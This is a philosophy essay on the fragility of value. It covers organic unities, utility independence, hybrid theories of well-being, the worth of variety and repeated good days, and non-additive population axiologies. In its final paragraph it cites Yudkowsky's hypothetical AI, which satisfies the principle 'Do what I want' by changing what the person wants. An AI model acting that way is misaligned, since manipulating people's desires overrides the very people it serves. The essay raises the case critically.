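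Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed multi-attribute utility theory in the 1970s to help people choose between options with several good and bad features, and they worked out when such rules are appropriate. Their central condition is *utility independence*. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney 1975) defines a feature as utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles over that feature alone do not depend on the levels of the others. If each of two features is utility independent of the other, the value of the whole is either additive or "multiplicative". For three or more features, Keeney also requires that certain trade-offs between pairs of features do not depend on the rest.

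Keeney's multiplicative form is more general than the product rule. For the enjoyed discovery, with x as the score of the discovery and y as the score of the enjoyment, it could be

V = 0.05x + 0.10y + 0.85xy

When both scores are 1, the terms are Moore's 5, 10 and 85, each divided by 100. If the discovery is missing, the enjoyment is still worth 0.10. The formula is additive when the values of the two parts alone add up to 1, which makes the xy term zero. It is a pure product when each part is worth nothing without the other.

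Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, gave exact conditions for the pure product. Each part, except perhaps one, must have a zero level at which the condition of the other parts makes no difference. Gambles over each of these parts must also pass a test of invariance. For example, if half the possible enjoyment for certain is as good as a coin toss between full enjoyment and none when there is a great discovery, the same must be true when there is a modest one.

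The minimum rule fails this test. If the discovery scores 1, half the enjoyment for certain gives 0.5, and the coin toss also averages 0.5. If the discovery scores 0.5, half the enjoyment for certain still gives 0.5, but the toss gives either 0.5 or 0, which averages 0.25. Under the product rule, both options give 0.25 in that case, so they remain equally good.

Miyamoto and colleagues were interested in how to combine length of life with quality of health. Their zero condition is obviously true, because zero years in good health and zero years in bad health are the same outcome. Invariance is less certain. They mention a patient whose condition was almost intolerable but who wanted to live at least five more years to see his son graduate. For someone like him, more time may be good up to a point and bad after it, while in better health more time would always be good. His attitude to gambles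 over length of life would then depend on his health.

The zero condition has no such obvious support for the goods in Moore's and Yudkowsky's examples. A universe of unfelt discoveries differs from a universe with no discoveries, even if neither contains any enjoyment. Calling them equally worthless is a judgement about value, and someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself will reject it.

Without invariance, the zero condition does not guarantee a product either. Abbas describes a cancer patient for whom the worst level of either health or consumption makes an outcome as bad as it can be. But this patient's attitude to risks to his quality of life depends on how much he can consume, so one cannot evaluate his outcomes by multiplying a health score by a consumption score.

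Moore's principle gives no reason to prefer any of the three rules, since it permits some wholes to be additive and leaves open how the others work. His example of aesthetic appreciation fits none of them. With the figures used earlier, removing the true belief leaves 60 per cent of the value, while removing either the emotion or the awareness of beauty leaves 3 per cent. An equally weighted average would leave 67 per cent in each case, and a product or a minimum would leave nothing. A closer fit is to multiply the scores for awareness and emotion by each other and by a number that runs from 0.6 without the belief to 1 with it.

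## Goods that need both a worthy object and a fitting attitude

Several philosophers have suggested that well-being, or how good a life is for the person living it, depends on a combination of two things. One is something worth having or doing, such as knowledge, friendship or painting well. The other is a favourable attitude towards it, such as enjoyment or desire. Philosophers call these views *hybrid theories* of well-being.

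The best-known discussion of such goods comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) compares theories on which happiness or fulfilled desires make a life good with theories on which certain things, such as knowledge and the awareness of beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them. Both kinds of theory face objections. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could make great progress in mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If getting what one wants is all that matters, counting grass could be best for him. Against the second kind of theory, hedonists argue, much as Sidgwick did about beauty, that knowledge would be worthless to someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue, so all the value must lie in the enjoyment.

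Like Moore, Parfit replies that this does not follow if there are organic unities. He suggests, without committing himself to the view, that perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, would then have "little or no value". Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, suspects that Parfit found this view the most attractive, but isn't sure it fully answers the worry about lives that leave the people living them unmoved.

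Susan Wolf has a similar theory of meaning, which she distinguishes from both happiness and morality. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) says that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Smoking pot all day does not make a life meaningful, even for someone who loves it, and neither does a worthwhile job that bores the person doing it. Wolf also requires active engagement, such as creating or protecting the thing one loves, so meaning depends on all three conditions. But a life could lose all its meaning and keep much of its value, because it can still be pleasant and do other people good.

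Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, explores the idea that being well off consists in enjoying objective goods. Hurka reports that Kagan thinks these goods alone do nothing to make a person well off, and that enjoying anything else does little at best. The good and the enjoyment need not happen at the same time. Woodard's *Hybrid Theories* includes an example from the philosopher Robert Adams in which someone swims the English Channel, cold and anxious for most of the way, and savours the achievement afterwards.

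### How much each part is worth alone

How fragile these goods are depends on whether the theory gives the object and the attitude some value on their own (a moderate theory) or none (a radical theory). The figures below are invented.

| Theory | Knowledge alone | Enjoyment alone | Both together | Lost with the enjoyment | Lost with the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
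| Moderate, but close to radical | 5 | 10 | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Moderate | 45 | 40 | 100 | 55% | 60% |
| Asymmetrical | 60 | 0 | 100 | 40% | 100% |

Losing either part removes nearly all the value only on the top two theories in the table. On the third, it removes just over half. Hurka also describes asymmetrical theories, on which only one part has value on its own. On the asymmetrical theory in the table, a person who stops enjoying her knowledge keeps most of the value.

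A radical theory like Parfit's also applies to every good in a life. If an illness took away all of a person's enjoyment and desire, the theory implies that her friendships, knowledge and work would all become worthless to her at once, even if nothing else about them changed.

The attitude must be directed at the worthy object. Someone who reads a poem with indifference while enjoying a piece of chocolate has both a worthy activity and a pleasure, but Hurka points out that hybrid theorists do not have this combination in mind. He therefore objects to Parfit's remark that hedonists saw half of the truth, because hedonists value pleasures simply as pleasures, including the pleasure of chocolate. If a reader stops enjoying poetry, more pleasure from chocolate will not replace that enjoyment.

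### Achievement without joy

In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) imagines a man who, through a genetic fluke, cannot feel pleasure or pain, satisfaction or dissatisfaction. He pursues worthwhile goals with unusual success because neither fear nor distraction gets in his way. Sarch admits that this life is cold and robotic but thinks it has some value for the man. It also seems much better than an equally joyless life spent watching paint dry.

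Theories on which only enjoyment has value imply that the two lives are equally good. Sarch examines in detail one such theory, by the philosopher Fred Feldman, which multiplies a pleasure's intensity by its duration and by a number for how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. If the man feels no pleasure, the product is zero, whatever he has achieved.

Sarch adds that most people would prefer a life without pleasure or pain to being dead, even setting aside what they could do for others. He considers the objection that this preference comes from an irrational fear of death, but sees no independent reason to call the fear irrational. However, evolution could have given us the fear whether or not such a life is worth anything, so the preference is weak evidence, and the comparison with the paint-watcher is more persuasive.

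Parfit's wording gives a radical theorist a good reply. The achiever has goals that guide what he does, so in an ordinary sense he wants to reach them. If the attitude that matters is wanting, his life contains both a worthy object and a fitting attitude, while the paint-watcher's lacks a worthy object. Parfit is inconsistent about this, because he also says that knowledge and love have no value when they are entirely devoid of pleasure. Sarch's case counts against that claim, but not against a theory based on wanting.

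Someone who insists on enjoyment could deny that the joyless life is good for the man. Woodard observes that we don't usually treat unenjoyed achievements as a decisive objection to hedonism, and sees no obvious reason to be stricter with hybrid theories. Sarch prefers a theory on which happiness and success can each give a life some value without the other. He developed its mathematics further in *Multi-Component Theories of Well-being and Their Structure* (2012).

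Another problem concerns lives with almost no pleasure. Pummer (2017), in *Lopsided Lives*, considers theories that cap how good a life can be if it has too little pleasure or too much pain, but set no cap on lives just past the threshold. Two nearly identical lives could then differ in value by any amount, which he finds implausible. Multiplying pleasure by achievement has this result. A life with a million units of achievement is worth 10,000 if it has 0.01 units of pleasure, but nothing if it has no pleasure.

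A radical theorist can avoid the jump by taking the lower of the two scores instead of their product, so that the speck of pleasure changes the value by only 0.01. But then, in a life with 10 units of pleasure, raising achievement from 5 to 10 adds 5 to the value, while raising it from 10 to a million adds nothing. Pummer objects to this kind of insensitivity too, so a radical theorist has to decide which result is easier to accept.

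### Painting only for money

Sarch's achiever may seem badly off just because he has no pleasure, which is a separate good. Hurka therefore imagines a Picasso who paints, and a Tiger Woods who plays golf, only for the money. Both have plenty of other pleasures, including love and good food, and Woods enjoys walking down the fairways in the sunshine. But neither cares about his work for its own sake, and either would switch to counting blades of grass if it paid better.

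On a radical theory, these men would be no worse off if they earned the same money by counting grass. Hurka thinks their actual lives are considerably better than that. The appeal to wanting does not help here, because they want to paint or play golf only as a means.

Kagan distinguishes how well a person's life is going from how well off the person is. A radical theorist can use this distinction to reply that Picasso's life contains something splendid, which explains our judgement, but that it does him no good because he doesn't care about it. Picasso would presumably agree that he'd lose nothing by switching to grass at the same pay. Woodard notes that critics may insist their judgement is about well-being, not some other way a life can be valuable.

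This reply makes it harder to use hybrid theories to show that value is fragile. If the painting makes Picasso's life good in some way even though he is indifferent to it, then removing his love of painting destroys the benefit to him but not the value of the state of affairs. Moore and Yudkowsky were asking how good whole states are, not only how good they are for somebody. A person's well-being could be extremely fragile even if the value of the world that contains it was not.

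Hurka also doubts that a radical theorist has any principled reason to deny that excellent painting is good by itself. Such a theorist already accepts one objective good, the combination of a worthy activity and a love of it. If she replies that painting merits love without being good, she cannot say that we should love it because it is good. She then needs another explanation of why painting deserves love more than counting grass does.

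### Pleasure in a false theory

Hurka uses Aristotle's physics, which was largely false, to test the attitude without its object. If Aristotle took pleasure in his supposed knowledge of the laws of motion, he was enjoying knowledge he did not have. On a radical theory, this pleasure has no value. Hurka thinks it was significantly good, because it was a fitting response to knowledge, the same response Aristotle would have had if his physics had been true. He compares it to being pleased by false news of a friend's success, which is still kind and still seems good.

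But Aristotle had more than a pleasant illusion, because he reasoned hard about difficult questions, and rational activity is on Parfit's own list of worthy things. A radical theorist can say that Aristotle's enjoyment of his reasoning was good whether or not he reached the truth. A purer case of illusion would be a man who wakes from a dream convinced, to his delight, that he has discovered the laws of motion. His delight may have some value, but it is much less obvious that it has a lot. The comparison with kindness is also weaker here, since delight in one's own supposed discoveries can be mere vanity.

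Everyday pleasures are harder for a radical theorist to explain. Woodard describes an example from the philosopher Brad Hooker, in which a man called Ajay already pursues some worthwhile goals and then discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed. His life seems to have become slightly better for him. Kagan suggests that bodily pleasure may always be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body, which would supply the worthy object, but Woodard points out that this doesn't cover someone who enjoys counting grains of sand. Hurka would treat pleasure as a separate good and add its value to whatever value the combination has. The drink would then improve Ajay's life even if a radical theory is right about knowledge and the love of it, but his life would also keep some value if the worthy things were gone.

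### Whether the attitude makes the value subjective

Most defenders of hybrid theories present them as a compromise between subjective and objective views, because one of the two parts is an attitude. Hurka argues that this description is misleading, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Being a pleasure is not enough to make an attitude count, since enjoying chocolate while reading a poem adds nothing to the value of the reading.
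2. Being a pleasure in what one is doing is not enough either, since enjoying the counting of grass adds nothing to the value of the counting.
3. The attitude counts because it fits its object, as enjoyment fits a good poem.
4. Whether an attitude fits its object does not depend on any further attitude, such as being pleased that one enjoys poetry.
5. So the attitude contributes to the value of the whole because of an objective property.

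A reader who loves poetry and despises herself for it still has a fitting attitude. If her love of a poem and her reading of it form a valuable whole, that whole is valuable whatever she thinks of it. Wolf likewise gives no special authority to a person's own opinion of what is worthy, so her pot-smoker could be sure that his habit is worthy and still be wrong.

Hurka supports his view with attitudes that are fitting but unpleasant, such as shame at a malicious desire or regret about a failure. If fit is what matters, the combination of a real failure and regret about it should have some value too, even though regret is painful. Suppose that combining a fitting attitude with its object adds 10, and that the feeling itself is worth 5 if pleasant and −5 if painful. Delight in a success then adds 15 to the value of the success, and regret adds only 5 to the (negative) value of the failure. The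 combination adds 10 in both cases, so delight is better only because pleasure is better than pain.

Many people will doubt that regret has this kind of value. They can say that an attitude adds value only if it is pleasant as well as fitting. Moore was close to this position, since he thought that pleasure adds far more to a good whole than it is worth alone. Hurka objects that this view doesn't explain why only pleasant responses should add value. Enjoyment responds to what is good in a poem, which is a reason to think the two are worth more together, but regret responds just as well to what is bad in a failure. The objection is fair, but someone who finds it obvious that enjoying a success is a great good and that regretting a failure is not may be more confident of those judgements than of any explanation.

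Requiring pleasantness would, at most, give subjectivism a limited role. Parfit thinks that an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it. If he is right, a person's wants help determine whether the combination has value, but only when the object is worthy, so wanting to count grass would still not make counting it good.

The two readings differ on what would destroy the value of the combination. If fit is enough, a scientist who can no longer enjoy her work but still wants to understand nature for its own sake keeps that value and loses only the separate value of the pleasure. If pleasantness is also necessary, she loses both. Kagan goes further and requires pleasure in particular, so a reader who fulfills her desire to be reading poetry is still not made well off by it unless she enjoys it.

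### A whole that may be only a sum

If Hurka is right about Picasso and Aristotle, each part has considerable value by itself. The two could still be worth more together, but the usual evidence for this becomes much weaker. Someone with knowledge she doesn't enjoy is worse off than someone who enjoys it. We should expect this if knowledge and the love of knowledge are separate goods, since she has only one of them. Hurka asks how we could tell that the shortfall is any greater than the value of the missing part.

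He finds no extra value in a similar case involving two people. If you are pleased that a friend is happy, he thinks the situation's value is the value of her happiness plus the value of your pleasure, and that your being right about her adds nothing. He does not claim to have refuted hybrid theories, and he allows that goods within one person's life may work differently. But if the value is only a sum, at most one of the two losses can destroy most of it.

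Moore's way of testing the value of true belief suggests that we can answer Hurka's question by keeping both parts and breaking the connection between them. Suppose that Dana and Erin have each proved a theorem, and that each wrongly believes she has also proved a second, equally important one. Dana is delighted with the theorem she didn't prove and indifferent to the one she did, while Erin's attitudes are the reverse. Each has one piece of knowledge and one pleasure, and their pleasures are equally strong and fitting, so if the value is only the sum of the parts, they are equally well off.

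Erin seems better off than Dana, which is some evidence that the connection itself has value. But a radical theorist has to say that Dana's theorem and her delight are together worth nothing to her. Even someone who claims only that losing either part would destroy 90 per cent of Erin's good must accept that Dana has at most a fifth as much good as Erin. That is far harder to believe than that Erin is better off.

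## Variety, order and repetition

The experience in Yudkowsky's endless replay can have both a worthy object and a fitting attitude. Suppose that a mind hears a magnificent piece of music, understands it and loves it, and then hears it again in exactly the same way until the end of time. Every hearing combines something good with enjoyment of it. If this future is still poor, the reason must lie in how its moments are related to each other. A realist who wants to explain this without appealing to human boredom can say that variety among good things makes a whole better, whether or not anyone wants variety, and might say the same about the order in which they come.

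### Two paintings and a piece of music

Chisholm argued for the value of variety by comparing two pairs of experiences. A person can contemplate two nearly identical paintings, or one of the paintings and a piece of music. Suppose each experience is worth 10 by itself. The additive view implies that each pair is worth 20, but Chisholm thought the painting and the music made the better pair. If he was right, the two pairs violate monotonicity, just as Danielsson's two crimes do.

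Chisholm found this idea in Brentano, who recognised a good of variety and a good of progress. On this view, a process that goes from bad to good is better than one that goes from good to bad, even if both contain the same goods and evils. Both ideas fit poorly with the principle of summation that Hurka found in Brentano's book on right and wrong, since neither variety nor progress belongs to any single item in the series.

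The comparison requires only a ranking of the two pairs. In *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, Lemos (2010) counts it as a merit that Chisholm's definition also doesn't use a "sum" of values. Heathwood reports that Lemos, in a separate article on summation and variety, applied the idea to whole lives, as Chisholm had. They think a life whose days are suitably varied is better than a life spent doing exactly the same thing every day, even if the two lives have the same number of days and the days are equally good.

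This example is harder for Zimmerman to answer than John's malicious pleasure. He could say that "John is pleased" leaves out too much to have any value, but that reply is less plausible for a complete good day, which leaves out very little. A defender of the additive view could still follow Schwarz and add variety to the list of things that have value. Either way, we need to know how much variety is worth, and Chisholm's comparison gives only a lower bound. If the music is worth only 9 and the mixed pair is still better, variety must be worth more than 1, but it could be worth 2 or 200.

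The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave variety a more central role. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value depends largely on its unity in diversity, increasing with how diverse its material is and how tightly that material is unified. A blank canvas has no diversity, and one covered in random specks has no unity. Nozick called unity in diversity "organic unity", but he meant something that comes in degrees, whereas Moore's term concerns whether a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values.

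The endless replay ranks low on Nozick's account because the first hearing contains all its diversity, so later hearings add nothing to unify. Unity and diversity are not attitudes, so the account appeals to realists, but they also have to say which differences count. Yudkowsky points out in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that slightly different pixel colours would not stop a video game level from being the same thing over and over, though aliens with a finer sense of sameness might disagree. If nothing but someone's boredom separates trivial differences from important ones, the value of variety does depend on attitudes.

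### The order of a life

A second possible explanation is that a mind that replays one experience makes no progress. The American philosopher David Velleman gives the fullest defence of the idea that order matters. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he compares a life that begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement with a life that begins in bliss and slides into misery. Even if every moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, most people think the improving life is better.

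Velleman thinks that the value of a good period depends on how it relates to the rest of a life, not simply on how late it comes. Suppose a politician knows only that he will have ten years of success. He probably would not care much whether they came in his thirties or his fifties, but he would care whether they rewarded a long struggle or came before a collapse. After years of effort, winning an election and winning the lottery might improve his situation equally at the time, but only the election would make the effort worthwhile. Velleman concludes that no formula could calculate the value of a life from the amount of well-being at each moment, even if it took the order of those moments into account.

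He also objects that the additive view would let a happy childhood guarantee a certain amount of value in advance. Nobody who reads the opening chapters of a biography thinks that the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This is persuasive as a description of how we read biographies, but a defender of the additive view could reply that fifteen happy years are worth having however the life ends.

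None of this clearly shows that the replay is poor. Velleman makes an exception for lives with almost no narrative structure, such as that of someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death. He says the value of such a life is just the sum of its good and bad moments. Each hearing in the replay has a structure, but no structure connects one hearing with the next, so by the same reasoning their values might add up.

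Velleman argues, however, that good moments don't add up to anything for a creature that cannot think of itself as lasting through time, such as a cow, because he assumes that it cannot care about a sequence of them. If the replaying mind is such a creature, a million hearings are no better for it than one. But a million different pieces of music would be no better for it either, so the lack of variety would not be what makes its existence poor.

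Velleman's argument about the cow also involves attitudes, because he thinks that nothing can be intrinsically good for a creature that is unable to care about it under any conditions. This is weaker than requiring the creature to actually care, but it goes beyond anything in Moore.

Even if order matters, it seems to matter too little to make a good life nearly worthless. Reversing the improving life keeps all its moments, so any loss of value must come from how they are combined. Someone can prefer the improving life and still think the declining one contained a great deal of good.

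### Minds that cannot be bored

Critics of these examples reply that variety and improvement are merely useful. Heathwood attributes this reply to Feldman, the hedonist whose theory gives no value to achievement without pleasure. Lack of variety causes boredom, for instance, so a repetitive life usually contains less pleasure. When we are asked to imagine two lives with equally good days, we may still assume that the repetitive one is less pleasant.

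Velleman considers a similar explanation of the preference for improving lives, which is that people secretly think the pleasures and miseries of maturity are more intense than those of childhood. He answers that people asked for their reasons would not mention this. They would say that an improving life is better than a declining one. But people may not know what they are assuming, so their answers are weak evidence against Feldman.

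A better test is to imagine a mind that cannot be bored. Feldman describes a man called Porky, who spends many years enjoying himself sexually with pigs and never suffers from boredom, loneliness or disease. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, thinks Porky is badly off compared with an ordinary person, however long he lives. Boredom cannot explain this judgement, but Porky also lacks friends and knowledge, and many people find his pleasures degrading.

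We could instead imagine a woman who spends an excellent day with friends, forgets it overnight, and then relives exactly the same day a million times. She is never bored, but her friendships never deepen, and if she proves a theorem every morning, only the first proof is a discovery. Someone who measures the value of a life by adding up goods like friendship and discovery can therefore say that the later days are less good. The music example avoids this problem because hearing the music again can be just as good as hearing it the first time, at least if the listener does not remember it.

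Many people will still prefer a million different pieces of music even when repetition cannot bore anyone. Feldman then has to explain this preference as a habit of thought that formed in ordinary life and persists where it no longer applies. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account of boredom, on which exploring was once useful, gives this some support. Bramble speculates that the explanation may sometimes be the reverse, and that we lose interest in familiar things partly because we dimly recognise that they have fewer new pleasures to offer. The test shows that usefulness cannot be why variety matters to a mind that cannot be bored, but it doesn't settle whether variety matters to that mind at all.

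### A million copies of one good day

If variety does matter, how bad the replay is depends on how much value each further copy of a good day adds. Suppose the first day is worth 1, and a million different, equally good days would be worth a million.

| Rule for copies | Two copies | A million copies | Loss compared with a million different days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts fully | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0% |
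| Each counts less than the last, levelling off at 0.8 | 1.9 | about 800,000 | 20% |
| Each counts for nine-tenths of the last | 1.9 | 10 | 99.999% |
| Only the first counts | 1 | 1 | 99.9999% |

The second copy is worth 0.9 under both middle rules, which differ only in the value of later copies. Under one, the *k*th copy is worth 0.8 + 0.2/*k*, which never falls below 0.8. Under the other, it is worth 0.9 to the power of *k* − 1, which falls towards zero. We can't use a judgement about two similar paintings to decide which rule is right, because it concerns only the second copy.

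In general, if the value of further copies falls towards some limit L, the fraction lost approaches 1 − L as the number of copies grows. The endless replay loses nearly all the value only if L is close to zero. So anyone arguing that the loss is nearly total must show that very late copies, such as the millionth, add almost no value, and not only that each copy adds less than the one before.

Another chapter called *Well-Being and Time* defends the first rule. It argues that the goods that make up well-being don't diminish in value over time, and that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. On this view, narrative matters only when it affects a person's experience, so a replay loses no value if the experience is exactly the same.

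Bramble, though a hedonist, defends the last rule. He holds that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to the value of a person's life unless it brings a new quality of pleasure. He thinks bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while love, learning and art keep providing new ones, because people, ideas and works of art differ so much. Heathwood objected that Porky could visit different farms and use different drugs. Bramble replied that most of these changes would only give Porky new ways of getting the same pleasures.

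Bramble's view is a useful example for a realist because it doesn't depend on desire. Bramble thinks that an experience is pleasant because of how it feels, not because someone wants it, and that new kinds of pleasure make a life better whether or not the person cares about variety. For him, the differences that count are differences in how pleasures feel, so a new pixel colour matters only if it makes the pleasure feel different.

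The obvious objection is that familiar pleasures seem worth having. Bramble imagines smelling a gardenia, his favourite flower, for perhaps the hundredth time and being glad to be alive. He replies that such pleasures often contain something subtly new, and that even an exact repetition can refresh us and help us reach new pleasures. But the endless replay contains nothing new and leads to no new pleasures, so Bramble must say that its inhabitant would lose nothing if it ended after the first day. That is much harder to accept than the claim that a varied life would have been better.

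Pain makes the rule even harder to defend. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019), a reply to Bramble, argues that he must either treat pleasures and pains in implausibly different ways or accept that eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as eternal suffering. To illustrate the second option, suppose that two people each have one day of bliss and one day of agony. One then repeats the bliss forever, and the other repeats the agony. If repeated pains, like repeated pleasures, count for nothing, their lives are equally good.

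Suppose instead that repeated pains count fully. A slight headache worth −0.01 on each of a million identical happy days would then total −10,000, while the happiness would still be worth only 1. Her life would be terrible on balance, even though every day was delightful. A rule that gradually discounts copies has a milder form of the same problem, because most people would not discount the millionth day of torture at all.

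### Copies elsewhere in the world

A rule about copies must also specify which copies count. Bramble considers only copies within one person's life. But if variety makes the world as a whole better, a good day today may be worth less because someone in ancient Egypt had a day just like it.

A similar problem arises in debates about how many people there should be. If we judge a world by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, having a child may be good or bad depending on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. His objection also applies to many other theories on which the value of a world is not a sum of separate contributions from each life.

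Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that many of these theories give nearly the same verdicts as additive ones when there are enough lives that our choices cannot affect. The reason is easiest to see for averages. If N unaffected people have an average well-being of c, adding one person with well-being w changes the average by

(Nc + w)/(N + 1) − c = (w − c)/(N + 1)

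When N is very large, adding a few people hardly changes the divisor. Each new person therefore contributes an amount proportional to w − c, and their combined contribution is very nearly the sum of these amounts. The result is close to an additive theory on which a new life improves the world if its well-being is above c.

This can reverse the verdict in one of their examples. Ten billion people have a well-being of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, helping the ten billion gives the higher average, however many people we could create. Now suppose there is also a vastly larger unaffected population with an average of zero. The average then rises roughly in proportion to the total well-being we add. Helping the ten billion adds 10 billion and creating n people adds 1.5n, so creating people is better once n exceeds roughly 6.7 billion.

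Tarsney and Thomas think the unaffected population is very large. They estimate conservatively that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ humans alive today. Counting all vertebrates, most of which are fish, raises the lower estimate to about 5 × 10²⁰. The universe also appears to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if life is common, most of it may be beyond our influence.

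These numbers can matter a lot in practice. In one of their calculations, avoiding a catastrophe would allow 10¹⁷ future people to live, with twice the average well-being of the ten billion people alive now. If nobody else has ever lived, judging by averages makes it worth lowering present well-being by about 2 per cent to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If there are also 10²⁰ unaffected creatures whose average well-being is zero, reducing that chance by one in a billion is worth the same sacrifice.

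So their result doesn't remove the Egyptology objection. When the unaffected population is large, its average well-being still determines which new lives count as improvements. That average probably depends more on prehistoric animals than on ancient Egyptians, because prehistoric animals vastly outnumber ancient humans.

Not all theories come to agree with additive ones. Some give less weight to people the higher they rank in well-being. A large unaffected population makes such a theory behave like simple addition if the weights level off above zero, but not if each weight is a fixed fraction of the previous one. In the second case, adding one excellent life just below the best existing ones can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives would compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and think it is crazy.

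All the theories they discuss depend only on how many lives there are at each level of well-being, so they all imply that a million copies of one good life are worth the same as a million different lives that are equally good. But we can do a similar calculation for kinds of good day. Suppose that the rules for copies apply across the whole universe, and that every kind of day we could have has already occurred trillions of times elsewhere. If the value of each extra copy levels off at 0.8, each day adds about 0.8 in both the varied future and the replay, so repetition loses almost no value. If the value of each extra copy falls to zero, both futures add almost nothing. Either way, the varied future isn't much better than the replay unless it contains days unlike any that have occurred before.

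One response is to ignore everything that our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. In their example, two agents each judge outcomes by the average well-being of those who will live from the time of their own choice onwards. The first chooses between one person with well-being 0, who will die before the second agent chooses, and one person at −1, who will live later. The second agent then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6.

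If the first agent chooses the person at 0, the second will ignore that person and add one person at 6, since 6 is higher than 5, and the first agent will see an average of 3. If the first chooses the person at −1, the second will add three people at 5 to dilute the misery, and the average will be 3.5. So the first agent chooses the person at −1, although both agents would prefer the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

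Counting copies only within a single life, as Bramble does, avoids these problems, because no one else's days can make mine worth less. But if a million minds each lived through the same excellent day once and then ceased to exist, no life would contain a repetition, so every day would count fully and the total would be as high as if all the days had been different. Yudkowsky's replay fills space as well as time, so it could take this form. Someone who finds the replay just as poor when it is spread across many minds as when one mind lives it all needs a rule that applies across lives. They must then explain why an ancient Egyptian's good day doesn't reduce the value of the same day lived by someone now.

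## Whether realism can supply the fragility

A realist who thinks that losing one part can ruin a good state, and that nobody's wants explain why, can argue as follows:

1. Some states are good whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. The best of these states have jointly necessary parts, each of which must be present for the state to have much value.
3. When such a state loses one of these parts, what remains is worth little.
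4. Nothing of similar value readily takes the state's place.
5. Therefore, losing one part can destroy most of the value, whatever anyone thinks or wants.

An attitude can be one of the parts, as enjoyment often is, but the premises don't include the claim that an attitude makes the state good.

The argument shows only what follows if realism is true. The second premise is most plausible for goods like the enjoyment of a symphony, where the emotion and the awareness of the music each seem worth little alone. It is less plausible for achievement, if Hurka is right that Picasso's paintings would make his life better even if he painted only for money. So the argument may apply to only some great goods.

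The third premise differs from the second because a state that fails as one kind of good may still be good in another way. A couple who fall out of love may still raise their children well. Their love was necessary for a happy marriage, but much of the value of their life together could remain without it. Similarly, an endless replay of one good day keeps a great deal of value unless the later repetitions add almost nothing.

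The fourth premise is about the rest of the world. Suppose a friendship worth 100 depends on trust, and without trust the two people have only a habit of meeting, worth 10. The friendship is fragile, since losing one part destroys 90 per cent of its value. But if one of them then forms a new friendship worth 85, the world has lost only 100 − 10 − 85 = 5. Without the fourth premise, we can infer how much value one state loses, but not how much worse the world becomes.

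### Desires can have the same structure

A subjectivist can reject realism and keep the rest of this argument. In the example of the enjoyed discovery, the values of 100, 5 and 10 could be the strengths of a scientist's desires for the whole, the discovery alone and the enjoyment alone. Losing either part would then destroy just as much value as it does for a realist.

Whatever values a realist assigns to a set of states, someone could want those states in the same proportions, so holism about value does not support realism. The fragility of value does not support subjectivism either.

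*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, argues for a kind of fragility without relying on either view. They ask how many possible futures would achieve most of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. In one of their models, the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal, as could one with a wide variety of happy engineered drones.

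In this model, value falls quickly as factors are added. If each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, then each averages 0.5, but the product of N factors averages 1/2ᴺ. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and a future better than 999 out of every 1,000 would score about 0.48. The calculation is the same whether these factors matter because people want them or for some other reason.

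But the result depends on multiplying the factors, and there is little support for doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to the life of someone who has everything but suffers from chronic pain or severe depression. Such a life may be much closer to an average one than to the best. But pain and depression also make it harder to enjoy everything else, so the comparison may show only that one bad thing causes others.

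### When people's wants change

Realism does make a difference when people's wants change. Suppose a civilisation loses all variety, which reduces the value of its future from 100 to 5 by its members' own standards. If they then engineer themselves to love repetition, a simple subjectivism implies that they can restore the value to 100. A realist will say that the future is still worth 5 and that its inhabitants have merely stopped minding. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly raise the possibility that people could engineer themselves and their offspring to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances.

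Yudkowsky rejects simple subjectivism too. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he distinguishes two ways to understand a word like "sexy". We can let the answer depend on who is looking, or we can build one person's taste into the word, so that the answer depends only on who is being looked at. Yudkowsky understands "right" in the second way, as referring to a fixed and enormously complicated standard that covers people's survival, their happiness, their control over their own lives, and much else. On this view, if someone gave him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" does not mean whatever he wants at the time.

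The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler summary of this view, that "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky replied in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) by imagining an AI whose guiding principle is "Do what I want". The AI could follow this principle by changing what the person wants. Under a fixed standard, an AI that made everyone love repetition would not make repetition good.

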